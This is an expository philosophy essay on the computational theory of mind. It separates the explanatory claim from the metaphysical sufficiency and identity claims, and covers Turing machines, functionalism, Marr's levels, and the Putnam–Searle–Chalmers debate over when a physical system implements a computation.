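# The computational theory of mind as an explanatory theory and as a metaphysical thesis, and what counts as evidence for each

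## What the computational theory of mind says

The computational theory of mind (CTM) is the view that the mind is a computing system. If it is right, the brain carries out computations when a person recognises a face, follows an argument or works out a route home, and psychologists can hope to find out which ones. Philosophers took up the view as an answer to the question of how mind relates to matter, and most modellers in cognitive science take it for granted. Its defenders disagree about how much of the mind it covers. Colombo and Piccinini's *The Computational Theory of Mind* (2023) distinguishes strong versions, on which every mental capacity, including consciousness, is wholly computational, from weaker ones that cover perception, thinking and the control of movement but not consciousness.

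The theory means little without an account of what computing is, and most of the debate relies on one from the 1930s.

### Algorithms and Turing machines

An algorithm, such as long multiplication, is an explicit, step-by-step procedure for solving every instance of some kind of problem, with instructions so plain that following them takes no ingenuity. Mathematicians used the idea for centuries without a precise definition. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing 1936) gave one by analyzing how a person calculates on paper and reducing the activity to steps that a very simple device could carry out. The device, now called a Turing machine, has a tape of squares, each blank or bearing one symbol, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. Its machine table lists the rules that determine, from the current state and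 the scanned symbol, which symbol the head writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next.

The following table, taken from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* with the states relabelled, describes a machine that adds two whole numbers. The number n is written as n + 1 strokes so that even zero leaves a mark. For example, 2 is 111 and 1 is 11. A single 0 separates the two numbers, and 0 also marks every empty square.

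| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (never arises) | write 0, move right, go to B |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | leave it, move right, stay in B |
| C | leave it, move right, go to D | leave it, move left, stay in C |
| D | (never arises) | write 0, move right, stop |

To add 2 and 1, write 111011 on the tape and start the machine in state A on the leftmost 1. It erases that 1 and moves right into state B. In B it passes over the next two 1s, reaches the separating 0 and turns it into a 1, so that the tape holds 011111. Now in state C, it runs left over the 1s until it meets the 0 it left at the start. It steps right into state D, erases one more 1 and stops. That took ten steps, and the tape holds 001111: four strokes, or 3. (Why two erasures? Each input brings one surplus stroke, filling the gap adds a third, and the answer should keep only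 one.)

The rules in the table refer only to marks, not to numbers. The machine adds only in the sense that anyone who reads the strokes as numbers will find the right answer at the end.

Turing argued that some machine of this kind can carry out any calculation a person could do by rote. Alonzo Church proposed an equivalent thesis about the same time, and hardly anyone has disputed the Church–Turing thesis since.

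### A literal claim, though not about laptops

Defenders of the computational theory of mind (CTM) claim that an abstract computational description is literally true of the mind. Michael Rescorla's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, stresses that they do not mean this as a metaphor. On their view, silicon and flesh differ but share a common organisation, which the computational description captures. This is a stronger claim than that a computer can simulate the mind, since meteorologists simulate storms on computers without concluding that storms compute.

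A system can compute without being programmable. The adding machine above is a computing system, but it can only add, and nobody can load a program into it. Most Turing machines are like it. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads a coded description of any other machine's table from its tape and then does whatever that machine would do. Laptops are universal machines, apart from their limited memory. The claim that the brain is a general-purpose computer waiting for software is therefore much stronger than the claim that the mind computes. A defender of CTM can accept the second claim without the first, so the common objection that brains are not programmable does not refute CTM. Colombo and Piccinini concede that CTM is false if "computing system" means laptops and smartphones.

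Some early cognitive scientists relied on the stronger comparison. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, Allen Newell and others hoped that universality would explain why human intelligence is so flexible. The theory doesn't depend on that hope or on the details of Turing's device. It doesn't claim that the mind has an endless tape, or that it must pass every stored item to reach a particular one, as the adder does in state C. A mind also has senses and muscles, which the adder lacks.

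### From McCulloch and Pitts to Fodor

The idea that reasoning is calculation goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes, who in the seventeenth century described it as adding and subtracting. The modern theory starts with *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts. They assumed that a neuron either fires or does not, that it fires when enough of its inputs arrive together, and that a single inhibitory input blocks it. A neuron with two inputs then behaves like the logical "and" if it fires only when both are active, and like "or" if either one is enough. A network of enough such neurons can carry out elaborate logical operations.

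McCulloch and Pitts used an illusion as their worked example. If something cold touches the skin for only a moment, the person feels heat; if it stays longer, the person feels cold. They designed a net in which the "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one time-step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier and was silent the step after. The "cold" neuron fires only if the cold receptor fired on both of the last two steps. A cold signal lasting one step therefore triggers the heat neuron but not the cold one. The net is a small computational explanation of something people feel. McCulloch and Pitts added that quite different nets could have produced the same illusion, given other assumptions about the receptors.

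The philosopher Hilary Putnam brought the idea into the debate about mind and matter. In a 1960 paper, Putnam pointed out that a Turing machine's states are defined entirely by their role in the machine's operation. State C of the adder, for example, is whatever state the machine enters from B after filling the gap, and in which it moves left over 1s and switches to D at a 0. The machine could be built from gears or transistors. By 1967 Putnam was arguing that pain and belief are also defined this way, so that what makes a state pain is its relations to inputs, behaviour and other mental states. This view is called functionalism, and Putnam's version specifies those relations in a machine table whose rules include probabilities.

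In 1972, Ned Block and Jerry Fodor raised a problem for identifying thoughts with the states of a machine. A machine table has a fixed, finite number of states, but there seems to be no limit, apart from lifespan and memory, to the thoughts a person could have. Fodor's solution was to identify thoughts with symbols on the machine's tape instead.

### The main versions

In the classical version, which Fodor set out in *The Language of Thought* (1975), thinking consists of applying rules to structured symbols. The mind has a stock of basic symbols, which combine into sentence-like strings much as words do. A mind with the symbols JOHN, LOVES and MARY can build both JOHN LOVES MARY and MARY LOVES JOHN, which would explain why a person who can think the first can think the second. Philosophers call this regularity systematicity. As in the adder, the rules respond only to the shape of the symbols.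 Fodor's main argument for this version is that it would make rationality less mysterious. Logicians have shown that such rules can lead from true sentences only to true sentences, and engineers have shown that a physical machine can follow them. A brain that worked the same way could reason soundly without any non-physical ingredient.

Connectionists replace the strings of symbols with networks of simple units. Each unit has a numerical level of activation. It multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds it by the strength, or "weight", of the connection, adds up the results, and passes on a value that depends on the total. The network learns instead of following rules that someone has written, typically by comparing its output with the correct output and then adjusting the weights, layer by layer from the output back, to reduce the error. What it has learned is spread across many weights,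 and it is often hard to say what any one unit contributes. These networks tolerate noise and damage well, and they have done better at perception than at logic. The contrast with the classical version is less sharp than the rhetoric of the 1980s suggested. Some connectionists offered networks as a replacement for symbols and rules, while others took them to show how a brain could run a classical system. The second idea is coherent, since every digital computer is a network of logic gates.

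Neuroscientists who speak of neural computation usually mean something closer to the biology of the brain than connectionists do. Computational neuroscience builds models whose units stand for actual neurons, with firing rates and electrical spikes, and tests them first against recordings from cells, whereas connectionists have mostly tested theirs against behaviour. The kind of computation may also be different. A spike either happens or does not, which looks digital, but the timing of spikes varies continuously, and Piccinini and Sonya Bahar have argued on such grounds that neural computation is neither digital nor analog. One large model in this tradition, Spaun, has 2.5 million simulated neurons and performs eight different tasks. A model that relies on particular properties of neurons does not apply, as it stands, to a creature made of something else, yet philosophers were first drawn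 to CTM partly by the idea that minds could occur in very different materials.

### Representation

Most philosophers use "representation" to mean an internal state that stands for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly. For example, a visual state that represents a red sphere is accurate if there is a red sphere in front of the viewer, and otherwise the viewer is misperceiving. The classical version of the theory needs representations because its symbols are supposed to carry the contents of beliefs and desires. Fodor summed up this requirement as "no computation without representation". Many connectionists treat patterns of activation as representations, but a minority would drop the notion altogether. Neuroscientists routinely describe neurons as representing features of the world, but Piccinini's account of neural computation does not include representation in its definition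 of computing.

If computation requires representation, as Fodor holds, then showing that the brain contains no representations would also show that it does not compute. On Piccinini's view, CTM could survive that discovery. There is a fair case for Piccinini's view, because an "and" gate seems to compute even though it is hard to say what it refers to. The problem of implementation, which concerns what else a physical system needs to count as computing, is a separate dispute.

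### Marr's three levels

David Marr, who studied vision, used "representation" in a more practical sense, to mean a formal system that makes certain information explicit. Thirty-seven, for example, is 37 in Arabic numerals and 100101 in binary. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in Arabic numerals, and powers of two are easy to recognize in binary. The choice of representation also affects how hard it is to calculate, and multiplication is difficult in Roman numerals.

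The point is part of a larger scheme that cognitive scientists still use. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) argued that understanding a supermarket cash register requires three kinds of explanation.

The top level of Marr's analysis concerns what a device computes and why. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers think is fair. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the bill, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its charge. Marr notes that only addition meets all these conditions.

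The middle level describes how the function is computed, by specifying the notation for the numbers and the algorithm that works on them. A cash register typically uses Arabic numerals, adds the rightmost digits first and carries. The Turing machine above computes the same function by writing and erasing strokes, so it matches the register at the top level but differs at this one.

The lowest level is the physical material that carries out the procedure. A child adding on paper may follow the same carrying procedure as the cash register's transistors, though the materials differ. Marr's favourite example was a noughts-and-crosses machine that two engineers built out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set.

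The levels constrain one another only loosely, and this affects what counts as evidence. In 1976, Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed an algorithm for how the visual system matches the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception showed that it was the wrong one, so in 1979 they proposed another, which fitted better. Their account of what the visual system was computing stayed the same.

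### Where the theory stands

Colombo (2026), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry *Computational Theory of Mind*, describes CTM as the main paradigm in cognitive science and as a cluster of positions whose holders disagree about what kinds of computation matter and how they relate to the physical brain. He reports that some critics find the theory empty because any physical system, even a wall or a bucket of water, could count as computing. Others think it is the wrong approach to living, embodied creatures, or deny that computation could ever account for common sense, creativity, understanding or consciousness.

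The support is just as varied. Colombo cites the fruitfulness of computational models in psychology and neuroscience, and the success of artificial systems at learning, reasoning and language. These support different claims. A program that reasons well shows that some computation is enough for the task, but not whether human brains perform it. A model that predicts people's errors and reaction times is better evidence about human brains, but someone could accept it and still doubt that performing the computation is all there is to having a mind. "The mind is a computing system" can be a hypothesis about what explains thought and behaviour, or a thesis about what a mind is. Judging whether it is true therefore requires first settling which kind of claim it is and what experiment, measurement or argument could count for or against it.

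## The explanatory claim and the metaphysical claim

"The mind is a computing system" can mean at least four things, and it is easy to defend one with evidence for another.

- The modelling claim is that a computer can simulate mental processes, as it can simulate the weather.
- The explanatory claim is that computations the brain actually performs explain thought and behaviour.
- The sufficiency claim is that anything that performs the right computations thereby has a mind.
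- The identity claim is that mental states are computational states, and that this is their whole nature.

The metaphysical claim consists of the sufficiency and identity claims. It concerns what a mind is, in any creature or machine, whereas the explanatory claim concerns how human and animal brains work.

The identity claim is the strongest. If being in pain just is being in a certain computational state, then anything in that state is in pain, so the sufficiency claim follows. Since humans have mental states, it also follows that their brains compute. Given the fairly safe assumption that people's mental states cause their behaviour, the explanatory claim follows too. Much less follows in the other direction. Heating an iron bar is enough to make it expand, yet heat is not expansion. In the same way, performing a computation might be enough to produce a mind without being what the mind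 consists in.

### Storms, stomachs and sleepers

A computer can simulate a storm without producing one, and John Searle, a prominent critic of CTM, accepts the modelling claim in this sense. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle grants that a computer can simulate the brain as it can simulate weather, the stock market or airline traffic. Searle thinks this follows trivially from the Church–Turing thesis, but the thesis alone does not establish it, since it only concerns what a person could calculate by rote. In *Functionalism, computationalism, and mental states*, Piccinini (2004) points out that the behaviour of most complex physical systems diverges exponentially from any simulation of it, so the modelling claim is safe only if an approximation is enough. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, David Chalmers (2012) argues that it is. A simulation may not reproduce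 what a brain did on a particular occasion, but it can produce something the brain might have done if the background noise had been slightly different.

Critics also use the storm against the sufficiency claim, arguing that a model of a mind need not be a mind, since a model of a hurricane is not a hurricane. The comparison is less conclusive than it seems, because simulating a thing sometimes does reproduce it. A program that imitates a pocket calculator, for example, really does give you the answers.

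Chalmers offers a test for whether a simulation has a given property of the system it simulates. A property is an "organizational invariant" if it survives any change that keeps the pattern of causal interaction among the system's parts, such as moving the system, stretching it, or swapping a small part for another that does the same local job. Flying is not an organizational invariant, since an aeroplane can keep its internal causal pattern while sitting on the ground. Being a hurricane is not one either, because a hurricane needs wind and air. The hurricane example doesn't show whether having a mind is an organizational invariant. If it is, a simulation that reproduces the brain's causal pattern will have a mind, even though a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane. If it isn't, the simulation may have no mind.

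Digestion is a more awkward case, because in a sense a stomach computes. On Chalmers's account of implementation, every physical system carries out some computation, if only a very simple one. But the stomach's computation is not what makes it digest. Chalmers notes that his desktop workstation could carry out the same computation without breaking down any food. By contrast, the claim about minds is that a system thinks *in virtue of* the computation it implements.

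If the stomach also computes, then saying that the brain computes is not yet the explanatory claim. Cosmologists model galaxies with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change state by fixed rules, but nobody concludes that computing makes a galaxy evolve. By contrast, when someone presses 21, the division sign, 7 and the equals sign on a calculator, it shows 3. The natural explanation, which Piccinini uses as an illustration, is that the calculator divides the first number by the second. According to the explanatory claim, the brain resembles the calculator in this respect, not the stomach or the galaxy.

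Piccinini, in *The Mind as Neural Software?*, doubts that Chalmers can distinguish minds from stomachs. If the causal pattern includes enough detail to determine everything a system does, it will also capture the causal side of digestion. If it leaves out enough to exclude digestion, it may also leave out something that minds need. This objection seems less damaging for belief and learning than for experience. Digestion requires real food to break down, and no pattern of interactions guarantees that, however finely it is described. Chalmers can reply that belief and learning are nothing more than their causal roles. But he thinks causal roles probably cannot define conscious experience, and there he relies on a separate argument, in which silicon chips gradually replace neurons, so the contrast between experience and digestion depends on that argument.

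If the mind is literally the software of the brain, then a brain that was processing nothing could still have a mind, just as a computer that is switched off still has its stored programs. Piccinini finds this consequence acceptable, since people ordinarily say that someone who is unconscious still has a mind. Anyone who identifies the mind with the running of the program has to reject it. The claim that mental states are computational states is compatible with both views.

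### Block's distinction

*What Is Functionalism?* (Block, 2007) distinguishes two kinds of functionalism. Computation-representation functionalism is a view about psychological explanation. Its supporters want something like a computer program for the mind, which breaks each mental capacity down into mechanical steps that require no intelligence. Metaphysical functionalism is a view about what mental states are. Its supporters say that all pains are pains because they share a causal role, whereas physicalists say they share a physical property and behaviourists say they share a pattern of behaviour.

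Block uses a drinks machine to show how a machine table can define states. Suppose that a Coke costs ten cents. In state S1, a dime gets you a Coke, while a nickel gets you nothing and moves the machine into state S2. In S2, a nickel gets you a Coke and returns the machine to S1, and a dime gets you a Coke and a nickel change. You could crudely describe S1 as wanting the full price and S2 as wanting half of it. An engineer can use the table to explain why the machine delivers a drink after the second nickel. A metaphysical functionalist goes further, and holds that for a vastly more complicated table, occupying such a state is all there is to having a desire. (No functionalist thinks that the drinks machine wants anything.)

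Functionalists don't have to use machine tables, though. Block also gives a deliberately silly theory of pain: pin pricks cause pain, pain causes worry and loud noises, and worry causes a wrinkled brow. To turn this into a definition, replace "pain" and "worry" with variables:

y is in pain if and only if there are states x₁ and x₂ such that pin pricks cause x₁, x₁ causes x₂ and loud noises, x₂ causes brow wrinkling, and y is in x₁.

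The right-hand side contains no mental words, so the definition is not circular, and it doesn't mention computation either. A serious version would need a far better theory of pain, but it would have the same form. Block thinks the example also exposes functionalism's main weakness, since it seems conceivable that something could have a state with this causal role without being in pain. This is an objection to a view about what pain is, so a psychologist could accept it and still use a computational model to explain why people shout when someone pricks them.

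### Chalmers's two theses

Chalmers draws a similar distinction within CTM. His thesis of computational sufficiency is that the right computational structure is enough for having a mind and many particular mental properties. His thesis of computational explanation is that computation gives a general framework for explaining cognitive processes and behaviour.

Chalmers derives both claims from two premises. The first is that a computation is an abstract specification of causal organization. The second is that mental properties depend on causal organization, apart from whatever the environment contributes (you cannot know that it is raining if it isn't). Together they imply that any system with the right computational structure has the corresponding mental properties. Since the same causal organization produces behaviour, a computational description can also explain that behaviour.

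In a note added in 2011, Chalmers explains that the right kind of computation suffices for a mind by natural law, not by metaphysical necessity. In a world with different laws, something could have the organization of a human brain and no experience. If so, experience is not simply a computational state, so Chalmers accepts the sufficiency claim but not the identity claim.

The thesis of computational explanation is also looser than the explanatory claim. Chalmers does not say which computations the brain performs, only that computation is a suitable language for describing its mechanisms. In the same note he concedes that this may not cover everything about beliefs and other states that represent the world. His argument best supports the claim that where a mechanism explains cognition, a computational description can capture it. Egan (2012) argues that even this does not fit how cognitive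 scientists work, because their models typically do not meet Chalmers's conditions for implementation.

### Why neither view entails the other

Chalmers presents his two theses together. Piccinini (2009), in *Computationalism in the Philosophy of Mind*, argues that the corresponding general views, computationalism and functionalism, are logically independent. Piccinini uses "computationalism" for the explanatory claim and "functionalism" for the general view that causal role defines a mental state, with or without a machine table.

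Even if neuroscientists showed that computations in the brain explain everything people do, one could still consistently hold that pain is a particular kind of biological activity, or that there is more to consciousness than computing. Getting from computationalism to functionalism requires an extra premise, such as that the nature of mental states is entirely computational. But that premise is the identity claim, so anyone who uses it to get from psychology to metaphysics has assumed the metaphysical conclusion.

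In the other direction, suppose that a state is pain because of its causal role. It doesn't follow that the brain computes unless all functional states are computational, and apparently they are not. Block's example of a functional term is "carburettor", which applies to whatever mixes petrol and air and sends the mixture on to the ignition chamber, and carburettors don't seem to compute. Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism* that functionalists can also require particular kinds of concrete input and output, and even a real body, while holding that only abstract causal relations matter internally.

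Piccinini thinks that neither extra premise is especially plausible. The case for the premise that functional states are computational depends heavily on what counts as computing. On Chalmers's broad notion, any pattern of interaction among parts with finitely many relevant states counts. The premise then needs almost no further support, but the conclusion is correspondingly uninformative, since carburettors and stomachs compute as well. Piccinini prefers a narrower notion, on which a computing system has the function of manipulating strings of digits according to a general rule. "The brain computes" is then informative, but functionalism alone gives no reason to believe it, so the independence argument works on this notion.

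### Running them together

Philosophers have often missed the difference between the two claims. Paul Churchland argued in 2005 that functionalism is false because the brain is a connectionist system and not a classical one. Piccinini points out that this follows only if functionalism entails classical computationalism, which it doesn't. If Churchland is right about the brain, that counts against the classical version of the explanatory claim, but functionalists can accept the result.

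Piccinini's 2004 paper traces the confusion to Putnam and Fodor. When Putnam first presented functionalism, in a 1962 lecture, he allowed that a person's organization might be too complicated, or too different, for a machine table to describe. By 1967 he identified the organization with a machine table, with probabilities added. Piccinini finds no argument for the change, only Putnam's remark that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. Putnam's case against rival views didn't depend on computation. He argued, for instance, that pain is unlikely to be one type of brain state if mammals and molluscs can both feel it.

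Fodor similarly failed to separate functional from computational explanation. In 1965 he compared psychology to explaining an engine. You first work out that something has to lift the valves, and then find the part that does it, such as a camshaft. That is a functional explanation, but engines don't follow instructions. In 1968 he described a typical psychological theory as a list of instructions for producing behaviour. In 2000 he complained that people had widely failed to distinguish computational psychology from functionalist metaphysics, and cited his own 1968 paper as an example.

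Critics have also combined the two claims. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, defined "strong AI" as the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has cognitive states and that its program *thereby* explains human cognition. But even if a programmed machine did understand stories, it would not follow that people understand them by running the same program. Ten years later Searle separated the claims, using "strong AI" for the view that having a program is all there is to having a mind and "cognitivism" for the view that the brain is a digital computer. He observed that a fairly large number of people seemed to hold only cognitivism. Chalmers uses "strong AI" for the sufficiency claim alone, so the answer to whether strong AI is true may depend on whose definition is used.

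### Who accepts what

| | Modelling | Explanatory | Sufficiency | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | Yes | No | No | No |
| Piccinini | Yes, approximately | Yes, as an empirical hypothesis | Not committed | No |
| Chalmers | Yes | Yes, for mechanisms | Yes, by natural law | Not for consciousness |
| Sufficiency without explanation | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The table leaves out some differences between these positions. Searle rejects the explanatory claim because he thinks physical systems compute only relative to an observer who interprets them, so no fact about the brain could make the claim true or false. Piccinini defends the claim against the standard objections, but thinks none of the standard arguments for it is conclusive.

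The last row describes a logical possibility rather than a school of thought. Piccinini allows that computers might reproduce all or many mental capacities even if the brain is not a computer. If reproducing them in the right way were enough for having a mind, there could be minds that compute even though human mental states are not computational, and the identity claim would be false. Chalmers can't hold this position, because on his view the brain's own organization amounts to a computation.

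Chalmers and Putnam also start from different places. Putnam reached functionalism by modeling mental states on the states of a Turing machine. Chalmers starts from the idea that mental properties depend on causal organization, and uses it to argue that the right computation is enough for a mind. His idea is close to functionalism, though he does not think causal roles define experience. An objection to Putnam's starting point, such as evidence that brains are nothing like Turing machines, may therefore not affect Chalmers's argument.

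### Which claims can evidence reach?

Scientific discoveries can also count against the metaphysical claim. If neuroscientists found that human brains do not compute, the explanatory claim and the identity claim would both be false. The sufficiency claim could survive that discovery, but Chalmers lists other possible discoveries that would undermine his case for it. The laws of physics might turn out to be uncomputable in a way that affects cognition, or human abilities might depend on infinitely precise quantities. Cognition might also depend on a non-physical substance whose workings no computer could reproduce. He thinks all of these are unlikely.

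The explanatory claim can be hard to test. Chalmers says his version is not a bold empirical hypothesis, because one can express almost any theory of cognitive mechanisms in computational terms. He thinks this holds even for the mechanisms described by followers of the psychologist James Gibson, who oppose the computational approach to perception. More specific versions could more easily be shown false. If the brain stores and executes programs, it must have parts that work as memories and processors. Piccinini argues that only neuroscience can establish whether it does, so writing a program that does what people do is not enough.

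In the 1960s Putnam was more pessimistic. He held that empirical data could not decide whether the mind is a Turing machine or a more complicated automaton with probabilistic transitions and time delays, since a Turing machine can imitate the other device as closely as you like. Piccinini notes that Putnam never justified this claim. The worry is reasonable if the only data are what people do, but much less convincing if researchers can also look inside the brain, where a probabilistic process and a deterministic imitation of it might well look different.

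## When a physical system counts as computing

To test the claim that a patch of visual cortex runs a particular algorithm, a neuroscientist needs to know what it takes for living tissue to run an algorithm, and what the tissue would be doing if it ran a different one or none. Turing's mathematics doesn't settle this, since a machine table describes states and symbols, not cells. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, testing any computational theory requires first knowing what counts as computation in a physical system. The relation between an abstract computation and a physical system that carries it out is called implementation.

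On the simple mapping account, a physical system implements a computation if its physical states can be paired with the states in a machine table so that, whenever the system moves from one state to another, the paired states follow one another as the table requires. Hilary Putnam and John Searle both argued that such pairings are far too easy to find, though the account seems to work for an adding machine built from gears. If pairings are so easy to find that a rock implements every computation, then CTM is true of the brain only in the sense in which it is true of the rock. No experiment could then count against the explanatory claim, and the sufficiency claim would imply that the rock has a mind.

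### Putnam's rock

Putnam had once identified mental states with the states of an automaton. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he offered a proof that every ordinary open system, meaning one exposed to its surroundings, implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is a machine with finitely many states, like Block's drinks machine. Putnam starts with automata that take no input. As Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs it, the proof goes roughly like this:

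1. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because changing radiation and gravity from outside keep altering it.
2. Any collection of total states can count as one broader state. To be in the broader state is to be in one or another of its members.
3. An object implements an automaton over some period if its states map onto the automaton's states, and each physical state causes one that maps onto the correct successor.
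4. Given an object's state and the conditions at its boundary, the laws of physics determine what it does next, so each state in its history causes the following one.
5. Therefore you can cut any stretch of an object's history into pieces, and group the pieces to match any automaton you like.

A rock on a windowsill passes through four states in four minutes, p₁ to p₄, which differ only in how its molecules are moving. The two-state machine in the table below alternates between A and B, and the three-state machine cycles through A, B and C.

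| Minute | Rock's state | Two-state machine | Three-state machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p₁ | A | A |
| 2 | p₂ | B | B |
| 3 | p₃ | A | C |
| 4 | p₄ | B | A |

The rock "runs" the two-state machine if we define A as being in p₁ or p₃ and B as being in p₂ or p₄. It then goes through A, B, A, B, as the machine table requires. Grouping the same four states differently makes the rock run the three-state machine instead. This method requires that the rock's states not repeat. If p₁ and p₃ were the same state, that state would have to be both A and C in the three-state machine, so the mapping would fail.

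Putnam makes a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs, since a rock lacks the inputs and outputs they require. But he argues that anything with the right pattern of inputs and outputs implements the automaton, whatever happens inside it. This is still a problem for functionalists, because if behaving as if you had a certain internal organisation is enough for having it, functionalism reduces to behaviourism.

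### Searle's wall

Searle's best-known example is the wall behind him, which he says is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movement in it has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running any program, including any the brain runs. Searle doesn't prove this, and his main argument doesn't depend on it:

1. By definition, computation is the manipulation of symbols.
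2. Nothing in physics makes something a symbol, or makes two things instances of the same symbol.
3. So people assign computations to physical systems; they don't discover them there.
4. So nobody could discover that the brain is, in itself, a digital computer.

Searle compares computers with chairs. Explorers might find natural objects shaped like chairs, but those objects wouldn't function as chairs unless someone used them that way.

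Searle thinks that a tighter definition of computation, one that mentions the causal relations among program states, would probably rule out the claim that the wall is running WordStar. But he doesn't think this would solve the problem, because someone would still have to treat one voltage as a 1 and another as a 0. An answer to Putnam may therefore not answer Searle's argument.

### Chalmers's reply

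Chalmers accepts that the rock's states don't repeat. He doesn't object to the odd groupings either, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could exclude them. But he rejects Putnam's idea of a transition. In a machine table, the rule "A goes to B" means that if the system were in A, however it got there, it would go to B, not just that it did so on one occasion.

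The rock fails this test even for the transitions it did make. It went from p₁ to p₂ on a sunny morning, but if a cloud had come over, p₁ might have led to a state in neither group. Putnam replies, in effect, that an omniscient being could deduce the rock's next state from its present one, but he also lets this being know what the surroundings will do during the next interval. Chalmers objects that this is cheating, since it comes close to stipulating the next state.

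The mapping also leaves out transitions that don't occur during the run. Suppose the alternating machine has two more states, C and D, with rules taking C to D and D to A. It never enters them if it starts in A, but they are still part of the machine, and anything that implements it must be such that if it were in C, it would go to D. The grouping of p₁ to p₄ doesn't ensure this. Putnam has matched the rock to a *trace*, the sequence of states on a single run, rather than to the automaton itself.

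Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument. He adds a clock to the rock, which is any part that reliably steps through a series of states whatever the outside conditions, and a dial, which is any part that stays where it is set. With the dial at 1, he pairs the successive clock states with A, B, A, B and so on. With the dial at 2, he pairs them with C, D, A, B and so on. Every rule now holds reliably, including those for states the system never enters, because if the dial had been at 2, the system would have started in C and gone to D. Provided the clock never runs out, any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs.

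Chalmers accepts this result but attributes it to the automata's lack of input. Without input, a machine can only go through a fixed series of states until it falls into a loop. A wind-up toy could do that, but a mind could have gone through different states if the world had been different.

The test is harder to pass when the system takes inputs. When the drinks machine is in S2, the state where it has received a nickel, it must respond differently to another nickel than to a dime. If customers only ever use nickels, the machine alternates between S1 and S2, and a clock can match that. But the clock would carry on in the same way if someone put in a dime. To implement the machine, a system must be such that it would have responded correctly to coins that nobody inserted.

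Even this requirement counts too many systems as computing. One device might output 0 for every number it is given, while another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 regardless. Their outward behaviour is identical. If the first device also has a dial and keeps a list of every input it receives, you can pair each possible list with the state the prime-tester would be in after those inputs. All the rules then hold, so by the definition the first device implements the prime-tester, though it never tests whether a number is prime. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but thinks we probably have to accept it for automata of this kind.

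So he uses a different kind of automaton, the *combinatorial-state automaton*. Its overall state is a list of components, like the squares of a Turing machine's tape, and its rules determine each component's next value from the current values of the components and the input. To implement one, a system must have a separate physical region for each component, and the rules must hold for every combination of values. If you altered one region and left the others alone, the system should still follow the rules.

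A physical system is very unlikely to meet this requirement by accident. Chalmers considers an automaton with 1,000 components, each with ten possible values. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible overall states, and from each the system must move to the right successor out of at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would do this at less than one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰) raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with about 10¹⁰⁰³ zeros.

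That estimate assumes a pairing chosen in advance, whereas Putnam chose the pairing afterwards. Choosing it afterwards doesn't help enough if each part has only ten physical states, because there are then about 10⁹¹²⁷ ways to relabel the states and swap the parts around, far too few to overcome the odds against a match. The sceptic gains much more if the parts have enormous numbers of finer states to group together, and Chalmers's own remaining counterexample works this way. In it, every component records the entire previous state of every component, along with the input. With three components, the system triples in size at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger. No physical object could keep growing like this for long, but such a system is logically possible, and Chalmers concedes that his definition wrongly counts it as an implementation. He suggests requiring a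 uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but doesn't work out the details.

His definition may also be too strict. A computer with virtual memory is obviously computing, but it moves stored values from place to place, so no fixed region corresponds to a given component.

### Is a single run enough?

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) revives Putnam's argument in a weaker form, arguing that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a program. Chalmers can accept that, but he and Bishop disagree about whether a mind needs more than a trace.

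A 1989 argument by Tim Maudlin suggests that experience may not depend on what a system would have done with different inputs. Suppose part of a conscious system sits idle throughout an experience, and matters only to what the system would have done if its inputs had been different. If that part is blocked, the system no longer implements the same computation by Chalmers's standards, but everything that actually happens in it stays the same. It would seem odd for the experience to change or disappear. If it doesn't, experience can't depend on the full computation. And if experience depends only on the states the system actually goes through, Putnam's rock is again a candidate for having it. Chalmers says the argument deserves an in-depth treatment of its own, but he doesn't give it one in his 1996 paper.

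This is a serious problem for the sufficiency claim about experience, but I don't think it does much to weaken the explanatory claim. Explaining how someone catches a ball includes saying what they would have done if it had come in lower, which even the most detailed recording of one catch leaves out.

### Mapping, semantic and mechanistic accounts

Chalmers's account is a mapping account with added causal conditions. It rules out what Piccinini calls unlimited pancomputationalism, the view that every physical system performs every computation, but not the limited version, on which every physical system performs some computation. According to the *Review of Physical Computation*, Piccinini considers allowing even the limited version a problem, because a good account should separate things that compute from things that don't, and rocks and chairs presumably don't.

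Shagrir defends a semantic account of computation in *The Nature of Physical Computation*. He argues that laptops and nervous systems compute because they have certain semantic properties, roughly because their states are about something, while stomachs, hurricanes and rocks do not compute. This fits the way people talk about calculators, whose states stand for numbers. It also means, as on Fodor's view, that a brain without representations would not compute. Chalmers objects that content is too poorly understood to serve as a foundation. He adds that a Turing machine with a randomly chosen table may have no sensible interpretation, yet there is surely a fact about whether somebody has built one.

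Defenders of mechanistic accounts look instead at what a system's parts are for. Piccinini defines computing this way, without mentioning representation, and calls the internal states that a computing system manipulates by rule its vehicles. In *Does Computation Require Representation?*, he counts Marcin Miłkowski and David Kaplan among the others who have offered mechanistic accounts.

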